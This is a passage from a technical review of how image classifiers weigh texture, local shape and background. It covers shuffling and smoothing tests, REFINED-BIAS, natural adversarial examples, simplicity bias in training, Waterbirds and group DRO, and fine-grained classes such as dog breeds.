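| EfficientNet (convolutional network) | 98.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 |
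| Vision transformer | 97.7 | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 98.4 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with weakened texture and 83% with weakened global shape, but only 28% with weakened local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Longer training on more heavily altered images raised the local-shape figure to 62% for the same ResNet-50 design, but such training did not help EfficientNet. CLIP's image encoder, which learned from captions, came closest to people.

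The gap between 80% and 28% exaggerates the difference between texture and local shape, because the two treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that, with nearly the same settings as in the experiment, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the fine detail in an image, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the edge structure. A filter strong enough to remove most of the texture would have reduced accuracy more, though it would also have blurred more edges.

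Shuffling also adds straight seams between pieces that do not belong together. As a control, the researchers copied the seams from shuffled images onto unshuffled ones. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on images with seams alone and 7% on shuffled images, so the seams could account for up to half of the drop in accuracy. Some of that half is real loss of shape, because the seams interrupt contours. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with seams alone and 35% after shuffling, so the seams explain little of its drop.

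The scoring rule had a smaller effect. When the top answer counted regardless of its probability, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% instead of 28% under the 6-by-6 shuffle. The effect of the modern training is harder to interpret because it includes methods that cover or replace rectangular parts of the training images. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between these methods and shuffling may affect the results. The modern ResNet-50 may depend less on local shape, or its training may merely have prepared it for images broken into pieces.

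The finding also held when Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Retained accuracy averaged 62% with weakened texture and 24% with weakened local shape, and local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of classes. Zebras, spider's webs, guacamole and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. Weakening texture caused a 38% loss of accuracy, nearly twice the 20% loss with 16 categories. The two tests use different photographs as well as different classes, but it makes sense that surface detail matters more when a network has to separate similar animals and objects.

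The paper's title states that these networks "are not biased towards texture", which is fair if it means that they depend more on local shape than on texture. But they depend heavily on texture compared with people. With the bilateral filter, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and accuracy on the original images scores 1.

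On ordinary photographs, shuffling did by far the most damage. Most of the medical networks depended strongly on colour, which is plausible for stained tissue and skin lesions. The one exception was trained on only greyscale images. The satellite networks lost the most from weakened texture. Many of their classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are patterns rather than objects with an outline. All the networks had the same design, so these differences must come from the data and the training.

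Pretraining on ImageNet made the satellite-image networks rely somewhat more on shape and reduced the damage from weakened texture or colour, in some cases by up to 20%. With photographs, the researchers also weakened two cues at once. Networks did best when only shape was left intact, did worse with only texture, and failed almost completely with only colour.

### One cue per picture

Kim and colleagues criticised the textures and scoring of the cue-conflict test and built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, whose images never contain conflicting cues. It uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. Each class has 300 source images, for a total of 6,000.

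To make a shape picture, a program separates the object from its background, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them so that no grid is visible. The researchers then discarded pictures that came out badly. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, compared with 78% and 42% on cue-conflict images.

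The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking of answers:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of pictures and rᵢ is the rank of the correct class for picture i. If a network ranks the correct class first, second and hundredth on three pictures, its sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be one in three and would treat the second and hundredth places alike. Kim and colleagues calculate the score separately for shape pictures and texture pictures, so a network can do well or badly on both.

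| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, modern training (recipe "A1") | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| CMT-B (transformer with convolutions) | 0.89 | 0.62 |

A standard ResNet-50 thus recognises contours and surface patterns about equally well, although it strongly favours texture on cue-conflict images. Modern training improved both abilities, and among 32 versions of ResNet-50, those more accurate on ImageNet tended to score higher on both. Convolutional networks whose units can draw on a wider region of the image were more sensitive to shape (correlation 0.94) and less sensitive to texture. BagNets, whose units draw only on small patches, are the extreme case of a narrow region.

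These scores come closest to measuring whether one cue is sufficient by itself. They do not measure which cue a network needs in an ordinary photograph, where both are present. Comparing the two columns is riskier than comparing rows because the shape pictures and texture pictures show different classes. A network could score higher on texture because strawberries are easier to recognize than hourglasses. White contours on black also look less like a photograph than rearranged patches of real surface do.

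The results also depend on which classes are tested. With the distinctive classes Kim and colleagues chose, all four kinds of training meant to encourage shape produced a statistically significant increase in shape preference, but none did when they repeated the analysis with classes that lack a distinctive shape or texture. They take this as a reason to use distinctive classes, but the results may then not carry over to classes such as car models, which share most of their shape and surface.

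Kim and colleagues also consider it a strength that REFINED-BIAS detects these increases, which the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues does not reliably do. This argument has limited force because it depends on the training methods working as intended, which is one of the things a test should establish. A network might also become better at using contours without becoming less dependent on texture in ordinary photographs, in which case the two tests should give different results.

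### Textures in real photographs

All these experiments use altered pictures. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tried to measure the influence of texture in unaltered ones. They first ran networks on 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped", "grid" and "fluffy", and recorded which ImageNet class each network predicted. ResNet-50's confidence was almost 100% for over 25,000 of the pictures, or about 7%, so a texture alone can produce a confident prediction, though it usually does not.

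From these answers they calculated the Texture Association Value (TAV) of every texture i and class j:

TAV(i, j) = P(j | i) · (1 − Hᵢ) · P(i | j) · (1 − Hⱼ)

P(j | i) is the share of pictures of texture i that the network assigns to class j. P(i | j) is the share of pictures assigned to class j that show texture i. The entropy Hᵢ measures how widely the network's answers for texture i spread across classes, and Hⱼ measures how widely the pictures assigned to class j spread across textures. The formula works properly only if both entropies are scaled to between 0 and 1. Its value is high when the network assigns a texture mostly to one class and assigns few other textures to that class. ResNet-50 associates grids with window screens and, less usefully, paisley with aprons.

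Hoak and colleagues then decide which texture a real photograph contains by comparing the network's probabilities for the 1,000 classes with the 56 rows of association values and choosing the texture with the most similar row. They call the most common texture among a class's photographs the class's dominant texture. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher when a photograph had its class's dominant texture than when it had another.

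They then used natural adversarial examples from ImageNet-A, a collection that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). It contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, and people classify about 90% of them correctly. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded many more photographs and filtered them with two ResNet-50 networks. They discarded a photograph if either network classified it correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter, and they selected 80 of those.

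According to Hoak and colleagues, more than 90% of natural adversarial examples have a texture that differs from the dominant texture of their true class. In up to 60%, the texture instead matches the class that the network wrongly chose. They conclude that texture bias explains why natural adversarial examples exist.

### Is the 90% built in?

The texture label depends only on the network's output. Suppose a network assigns "honeycomb" a probability close to 1 for a photograph of a dragonfly. The photograph then gets whichever texture the network most associates with honeycombs. Any other photograph that the network confidently classifies as a honeycomb gets the same label, even if it shows a plain white wall.

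Applying the same procedure to ordinary photographs of dragonflies gives the dominant texture of dragonflies. The network classifies most of these photographs correctly, so their most common texture label is the one that goes with the answer "dragonfly". A mismatch between the two textures therefore means little more than that the network gave a different answer.

ResNet-50 gets every photograph in ImageNet-A wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues removed all those that their ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, and Hoak and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.00% for theirs. If the 56 textures were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, two unrelated classes would share a dominant texture about once in 56 cases, so one would expect a mismatch in roughly 98% of photographs even if odd camera angles had caused all the network's mistakes. The spread is uneven and related classes share textures,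 so the expected figure is lower, but "over 90%" is not clearly above it. The difference of 66 points on ordinary photographs has the same problem, since a wrong answer tends to produce a non-dominant texture.

Hoak and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement. Ten graduate students looked at ordinary ImageNet photographs and chose the best of four textures for each. They agreed with the automatic label 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". This shows that the labels often correspond to something visible, but ordinary photographs are an easy case. If a network correctly recognises a zebra, its output will lead to the label "striped", and a person will also choose "striped". A harder test would need photographs that the network gets wrong, which this check did not use.

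Some of the evidence is less circular. The photographs in ImageNet-A that ResNet-50 mistakes for honeycombs have similar textures. The network's outputs for pure textures are also closer to its outputs for ImageNet-A than to its outputs for ordinary photographs, so its wrong answers tend to be classes that textures alone can trigger. But those classes might also be its default answers for anything unfamiliar. A better test would have people, or a separate texture classifier, label the textures in ImageNet-A without seeing the network's answers. Hoak and colleagues considered a separate classifier but decided against it because they wanted to capture how the network itself responds to textures. That is a reasonable aim, but labels based on the network's own responses cannot explain its errors.

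### Background as a rival explanation

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and noticed several kinds of error. Texture and colour misled networks in some photographs of dragonflies. In other photographs, networks overgeneralised from a simple shape, for example by mistaking thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders). Networks also relied on the surroundings, associating snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Hendrycks and colleagues give no counts, so we cannot tell from their list which kind of error is most common.

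*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) argues that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds are an important cause of errors on natural adversarial examples. When ten volunteers cropped the photographs in ImageNet-A to the object, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2%. Cropping also enlarges the object, because the network receives an image of fixed size. With the object kept at roughly its original size, accuracy was 16.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to 16.9% to removing the background and the remaining 8 points to the larger object. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that merely enlarging each photograph and keeping its centre raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%.

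ResNet-50's gain from cropping needs some discounting, because the collection consists of photographs it misclassified, and almost any change to them can only raise its accuracy from zero. Networks that were not used to select the photographs are a fairer test. Cropping raised the accuracy of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, from 5.9% to 34.8%, and that of EfficientNet-B7 from 38.1% to 49.3%. Background therefore matters, but both networks still misclassified at least half of the cropped photographs.

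Background and texture can both explain the same error. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a network labels a garter snake "stone wall", influenced most by the stone ground beside the snake. This ground is part of the background and also has a stone texture. Cropping it out would correct the error whether we call the cause background or texture.

### Local detail under several names

The shuffling experiment conflicts with the BagNet results much less than it seems to, because the 6-by-6 shuffle destroys most of the squares a BagNet-33 uses as well as their layout. A BagNet ignores that layout, so a network that works in a similar way should cope well with shuffled pieces, yet the standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. But only about 2% of all 33-pixel squares fit entirely inside one of the 37-pixel pieces. The others straddle a seam after shuffling and combine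 unrelated parts of the image. With the 3-by-3 shuffle, about 44% of the squares stay whole, and ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy.

Both experiments therefore support the view that standard convolutional networks make heavy use of details a few dozen pixels wide. Researchers use different terms for these details. Brendel and Bethge call them "textures and local image features", and their examples include a cat's eyes and a typewriter's keys. Hoak and colleagues cite BagNets as evidence that texture dominates. Burgert and colleagues would count an eye or a key as local shape. This report uses "texture" to mean a repeating pattern, which includes a cat's fur but not its eyes.

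The evidence for texture in this narrower sense is weaker but not negligible. Smoothing surfaces impairs recognition far more in a standard ResNet-50 than in people, even though the filter leaves about half of the fine detail in place. But ResNet-50 also combines distant parts of an image more than VGG-16 does, and it is more than twice as sensitive to contours as BagNet-33, so the claim that such networks use only local detail is too strong.

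## Why training favours easy cues

Burgert and colleagues found that networks of the same design can come to depend on different cues, so much of the explanation must lie in the data and in how training turns them into weights. Training tends to settle on a simple rule even when a more complicated one would fit the data as well or better, a tendency researchers often call simplicity bias.

### How one cue crowds out another

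The loss depends on the classifier's predictions, not on the cues used to make them. If one dealer supplied all the training photographs of the BMW 3 Series, each with the dealer's name in the corner, the classifier can lower the loss just as well by using the name as by using the headlights.

Consider a tiny model that has to tell the 3 Series from the 5 Series using two numbers. The headlight cue is +1 for a 3 Series and −1 for a 5 Series. The name cue is +3 or −3, because the lettering is bold and a different dealer supplied each model. The classifier computes

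score = v · headlight + w · name

and converts the score into a probability, with positive scores meaning "3 Series". Both weights, v and w, start at zero. With cross-entropy as the loss, each training step raises a weight in proportion to the strength of its cue times the remaining error, which is one minus the probability of the correct class.

At the start, both classes have a probability of 50%, so the error is 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the first step raises v to 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and w to 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.75. The score of a 3 Series is then 0.25 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 92%. The error is now 0.08, so the headlight weight grows at less than a sixth of its initial rate. Without the dealer's name, the error would still be 0.44.

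| After ten steps | Headlight only | Headlight and name |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining error | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Headlight weight (v) | 1.55 | 0.41 |
| Name weight (w) | – | 1.23 |

The model now gives a 3 Series photographed by the other dealer a score of about −3.3, which means it calls the car a 5 Series with 96% confidence. Exceptions in the training data counteract this. If one photograph in twenty carried the wrong dealer's name, those photographs would account for a third of the update to the headlight weight at the second step, because the model gets them badly wrong.

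*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. In one example, a network learned to separate cats from dogs by light intensity and did not learn whiskers or the animals' shape, although both were visible in the pictures. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, with two classes and two coupled features of unequal strength, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in the weights.

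The same paper demonstrates this with two groups of points that a network can separate only by using both coordinates. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training and the usual regularisation methods made no difference. Ignoring weaker features can also be useful, because it prevents overfitting if the dominant feature is the right one.

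The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This stops the network from becoming extremely confident from one cue, so its examples keep producing a gradient for the others. With this penalty, the learned boundary used both coordinates. But spectral decoupling does not always prevent shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a small network still learned shortcuts on images of coloured or marked digits when trained with spectral decoupling, or with squared error in place of cross-entropy.

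### Easy cues against reliable ones

In the BMW example both cues were perfectly reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the easier cue is less reliable. They distinguished a cue's predictivity, how often it gives the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with two cues, made one more available by multiplying it by a constant, and compared each network's reliance on that cue with that of the statistically best classifier.

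When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the more available one. Amplifying that cue enough made them favour it even when it was right less often than the other. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and hiding the reliable cue behind additional nonlinear transformations also increased it.

Linear models were nearly free of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The BMW example differs because both cues were perfect, so the name was never wrong in a training photograph. When both cues make mistakes, there is a single best way to combine them, and a linear model can find it however large the cues are.

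For a simplified network with one such layer, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues showed that the cue with the larger product a · μ has more influence, where a is the cue's amplification and μ measures how far apart the cue places the two classes. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this rule, the less reliable cue has more influence once it is amplified by a factor of about 1.24. The derivation uses several approximations, and the main experiments on depth used a factor of 64, so the rule is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for the exact threshold.

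The same thing happened when the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network favoured the larger figure even when its colour was less reliable. Wolff and Wolff had found that a network's preference for a cue grows with the number of pixels it covers. Size can evidently outweigh reliability as well, which helps explain why a classifier can rely on the background rather than the object in front of it.

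### A proof for one simple case

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the whole course of training on an artificial problem. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two numbers differ and negative if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these numbers predicts the label by itself. The third number equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, so it is an easy but spurious cue. The remaining numbers are random.

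The network has one hidden layer and trains on a fresh batch of examples at every step. At first, the weights on the spurious number grow exponentially. Those on the XOR pair grow at a similar rate, but with a far smaller head start. Soon the network classifies most examples confidently by the spurious number alone. This leaves little gradient, so the XOR weights almost stop growing. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious number agrees with the label and 0% where it does not. Without the spurious number, roughly the same amount of data would be enough to learn XOR.

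The theorem assumes small initial weights, a low learning rate, large batches and a sufficiently wide network. Its most restrictive condition is that λ must be much smaller than 1/log d, so exceptions become vanishingly rare as d grows. This condition is needed because the spurious weights grow only while the network's confidence on the majority of examples is below 1 − λ. If one example in five were an exception, growth would stop at 80% confidence and then reverse. In simulations with enough exceptions, part of the network learned XOR after about 500 steps, and it went on to classify both groups well, although other parts kept the spurious cue.

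Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that computing the gradient on the entire dataset favours shortcuts, while computing it on small random batches favours the intended cue. Their analysis assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each cue and that the intended cue always indicates the correct class. In their experiment with coloured digits, the network learned the colour first and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour.

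These results conflict less than they appear to, because the XOR theorem requires large batches and almost no training examples that contradict the shortcut. In both accounts, the network learns the easy cue first. Whether the intended cue catches up depends on the batch size and the number of contradicting examples.

### How image preparation encourages texture

Convolutional networks can learn shape readily when the labels depend on it, so texture does not seem to be an easy cue simply because shape is hard to learn. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks directly on images with conflicting shape and texture cues, using one or the other as the label. In the fairest comparison, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the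 large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to do so.

The researchers found that the usual way of preparing ImageNet photographs for training had a larger influence. It cuts a random piece out of each photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of the area, and enlarges it to the full input size. A piece of a cat photograph often contains the fur but only part of the outline, so texture is the more dependable cue. When the researchers always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias on the original cue-conflict images rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in the three other networks they tested. However, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

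They also altered half of the training images at random. Applied alone, Gaussian noise raised shape bias to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%, while rotation had no effect. The next table shows the results of combining the changes, with each row adding one to the row above. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Answers matching shape (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Sketch accuracy (%) |
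|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + distortions on 75% of images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + three times the training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

The share of answers that matched the shape more than tripled, so shape bias did not rise merely because the network recognised fewer textures. Most of the improvement on sketches came from the early changes. Colour distortion and blur raised sketch accuracy by 6.6 percentage points without reducing ordinary accuracy. A higher shape bias is a poor goal in itself, because the last three changes added 26 points of shape bias but less than one point of sketch accuracy, and reduced ImageNet accuracy by almost five points.

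*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) changes the sharpness, contrast and colour of its training images over time to imitate how human vision develops as a child grows up. Imitating the development of contrast sensitivity alone produced as strong a shape bias as imitating all three.

### Birds on the wrong background

A background is often large, colourful and easy to recognise. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset to measure how strongly networks rely on backgrounds. Its images combine photographs of birds with pictures of water or land, and the task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

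The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any of four groups of test images, one for each combination of bird and background.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Standard, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Standard, strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 |
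| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |

With standard training stopped early, the network misclassified nearly every image in its worst group, as one would expect if it had learned the background first. With full training, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but reached only 60% accuracy on new images from the worst group. It had apparently memorised some of the exceptions without learning enough about the birds.

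Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues used the same images to test whether classifiers rely on the background only because it is predictive or also because it is easier to use. They kept the bird 99% reliable as a cue and varied the reliability of the background. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings fell far more than it would for the statistically best classifier. Accuracy on these birds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. The background's size and colour therefore account for some of its influence.

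Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method in the lower half of the table, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Success on waterbirds in water therefore no longer offsets errors on waterbirds on land. The method works well only if something stops the network from fitting the training images perfectly, because otherwise no group has any loss left to reduce. These experiments used either a strong penalty on the weights or early stopping. Compared with standard training, average accuracy was 0.7 points lower with the penalty and 4.1 points lower with early stopping. The method also requires a background label for every training image.

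### Hummingbirds and bird feeders

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset with one known spurious cue. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched all of ImageNet for spurious cues that nobody had planted. They split each class score of a ResNet-50 into components that captured different kinds of training photograph. For ten components per class, a person looked at the photographs that scored highest on the component and at a picture generated to maximise it. If these mainly showed something other than the object, the component counted as spurious. After a second person checked the results, there remained 322 spurious components in 230 of the 1,000 classes.

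To test whether these cues alone could produce a wrong answer, the researchers collected real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four networks classified bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and these were still classified as hummingbirds even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

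Only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs clearly show a feeder. It is still a strong cue because this kind of feeder appears in no other class, so every training photograph that contains one is labelled as a hummingbird. The network may well have learned what hummingbirds look like too, in which case relying on the feeder is a milder failure than ignoring the bird. Ordinary test scores do not reveal this reliance because the test photographs hardly ever show a feeder without a bird.

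Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of these cues into a test set with 75 photographs each. Their score is the probability that a network assigns a higher class probability to a photograph of the class than to one showing only the cue, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version with many more classes. The larger version has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so the network learns to distinguish them from hummingbirds and koalas. The test set includes only photographs that at least two of four networks misclassified, so the scores do not indicate how often such errors occur in practice.

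The researchers also propose SpuFix, a repair that needs no retraining. It removes what a known spurious component adds to the class score. This raised the original ResNet-50's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. ConvNeXt-L improved only from 0.803 to 0.819, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Vision-language models have similar weaknesses. *SpurLens* (2025) compared how often five such models recognised an object with and without a cue that typically accompanies it. For hummingbirds, the largest gap was between 2 and 7 percentage points, depending on the model. For sulphur-crested cockatoos, it reached 29 points in Llama 3.2, with a tree as the cue. Each figure is the largest among 32 candidate cues, so chance probably accounts for part of it.

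### Cheaper remedies and their limits

Recent methods try to use less information than group DRO. A network that classifies by the background may still have learned a lot about the bird, in which case refitting only its last layer on balanced data can be enough. This fails if there are no examples of birds on unusual backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) instead adds a training stage that makes a vision-language model less sensitive to backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stays above 90% even when every training bird appears on its usual background. The extra stage uses additional images, but they do not explain the whole gain, because a control with the same amount of data did less well. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that editing a trained ResNet-34 with only ten cleaned images substantially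 reduced its dependence on the background.

Adding exceptions helps, but the benefit depends on which ones. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares ways of selecting a smaller training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Raising the share of exceptions to 18.8%, the proportion the paper's own selection method produces, increased this to 63.7%. With the same proportions, choosing easy images gave 64.0%, while choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, which removed the benefit.

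Other methods are designed to reduce reliance on texture. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) add a branch to ResNet-50 that is trained to recognise whether an image has been blurred, recoloured or covered with noise, and they train the rest of the network to make this impossible. The network also compares parts of the image with learned prototypes. On cue-conflict images, the share of answers matching the texture fell from 55.1% to 29.7%, and the share matching the shape rose from 19.1% to 29.8%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 99.06% to 98.16%, which nearly doubles the error rate, and the test had only ten very different classes. Some of the improvement may come from the altered training images, since blur, noise and colour distortion reduce texture bias even without the added branch.

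Better results under changed conditions do not prove that a network uses more shape. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two additions to the loss meant to encourage the use of shape. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 68.3% to 68.6% with the first and to 69.1% with the second. They did not measure shape bias, and they acknowledge that the second method might exploit backgrounds.

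No remedy works best on every benchmark. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 methods, and eight of them came first on at least one of eleven benchmarks. In an earlier set of results that they re-examined, the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. This is partly because the benchmarks measure different things. Bell and colleagues estimate how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious cue by checking whether giving rare groups more weight in training improves predictions for the worst group. It does on Waterbirds but not on NICO++. They advise choosing a method that works on a benchmark similar to one's own data in this respect. This comparison requires labels for the spurious cue, so it cannot help with unnoticed shortcuts.

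## When texture is the right cue: dogs, birds and other similar classes

Training that discourages a classifier from using texture can also discard information the task needs, such as the difference in coat between two terrier breeds with nearly the same outline.

### Penalising texture in dog photographs

Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, developed a training method that discourages a network from relying on texture, with a strength they can increase step by step. It builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network without class labels. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists similar for two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two crops, and dissimilar for different photographs. Ge and colleagues also trained the network to produce dissimilar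 lists for a photograph and a scrambled version of it.

Two methods produced the scrambled images. The texture-based method takes two patches from the photograph, usually 96 pixels wide, one from the centre and one from a random place. It then fills a new image pixel by pixel, copying each pixel from a point in the patches where the surroundings match what has already been filled in, so a photograph of a dog becomes a sheet of fur. The patch-based method cuts squares between 16 and 72 pixels wide from random places and tiles them. Both methods preserve the fur and colours but make the dog hard to recognise.

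The loss for one photograph is

L = −log [ exp(z·p/τ) / ( exp(z·p/τ) + exp(α z·s/τ) + Σ exp(z·n/τ) ) ]

where z is the photograph's list of numbers, p that of its other version, s that of its scrambled version, and each n that of an unrelated photograph. A product such as z·p measures similarity, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. A larger α makes similarity between the photograph and its scrambled version more costly. Since the two share fur and colour, the network has to rely more on what only the real photograph has, such as the dog's outline.

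Ge and colleagues trained networks with α between 1 and 5 on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Shape bias on the original cue-conflict images rose steadily with α. The effect on accuracy depended on the test images:

| Penalty (patch-based) | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on drawings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 28.2 |
| α = 2 | 79.4 | 31.8 |
| α = 3 | 75.6 | 34.0 |

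At α = 3, accuracy at naming the exact breed in the dog photographs fell from 72.9% to 67.6%. When any breed counted as correct for any dog, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 97.7%. Ge and colleagues conclude that a preference for texture helps when a dataset has many fine-grained classes.

Naming the breed is also harder than recognising a dog, so any damage to the network would probably show there first. A strong penalty does cause general damage, making the network worse at matching two versions of the same photograph. But accuracy on breeds fell by 5.3 points, more than accuracy over all 100 classes, which fell by 2.3 points compared with no penalty, or 3.8 points compared with α = 2.

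The cue the network missed may not have been fur. After their first experiments, Ge and colleagues worked mainly with patch-based images, and a 72-pixel square can hold an ear or a muzzle, so the penalty acts on local shape as well as texture. The result is good evidence that telling breeds apart requires local detail, but weaker evidence that it requires texture.

### Classes that texture alone can identify

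Ge and colleagues also made a texture-based version of every ImageNet photograph and called the collection ImageNet-Texture. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 9.3% of these images correctly, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied widely between classes, from below 2.5% in 343 classes to above 50% in 15, including window screens and rapeseed, which have no well-defined shape.

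None of the 15 classes is among the 16 categories of the original cue-conflict test. Kim and colleagues point out that the surfaces of objects in some of those categories, such as the metal of boats and cars, reveal little about the class. A test built from such categories will make texture look less useful than it is across ImageNet as a whole.

The 9.3% figure probably understates how much information texture contains, since the network had never trained on such images. However, one of the two patches comes from a random place and may show the background, so some of the correct answers may not depend on the object's surface.

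Even a texture on the object itself can be inessential to its class. Hoak and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks associated a waffled texture with waffle irons and polka dots with shower curtains. The waffled surface is part of what makes something a waffle iron, but a shower curtain doesn't need polka dots.

### Plumage and habitat

Researchers can separate semantic texture from spurious texture more easily in bird photographs, because they can remove the background and leave the plumage intact. The standard dataset is CUB-200-2011, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Annotators marked each photograph for 312 attributes in 28 groups, such as leg colour and belly pattern. A spotted belly is strictly a texture, but a stripe through the eye is better described as a coloured shape.

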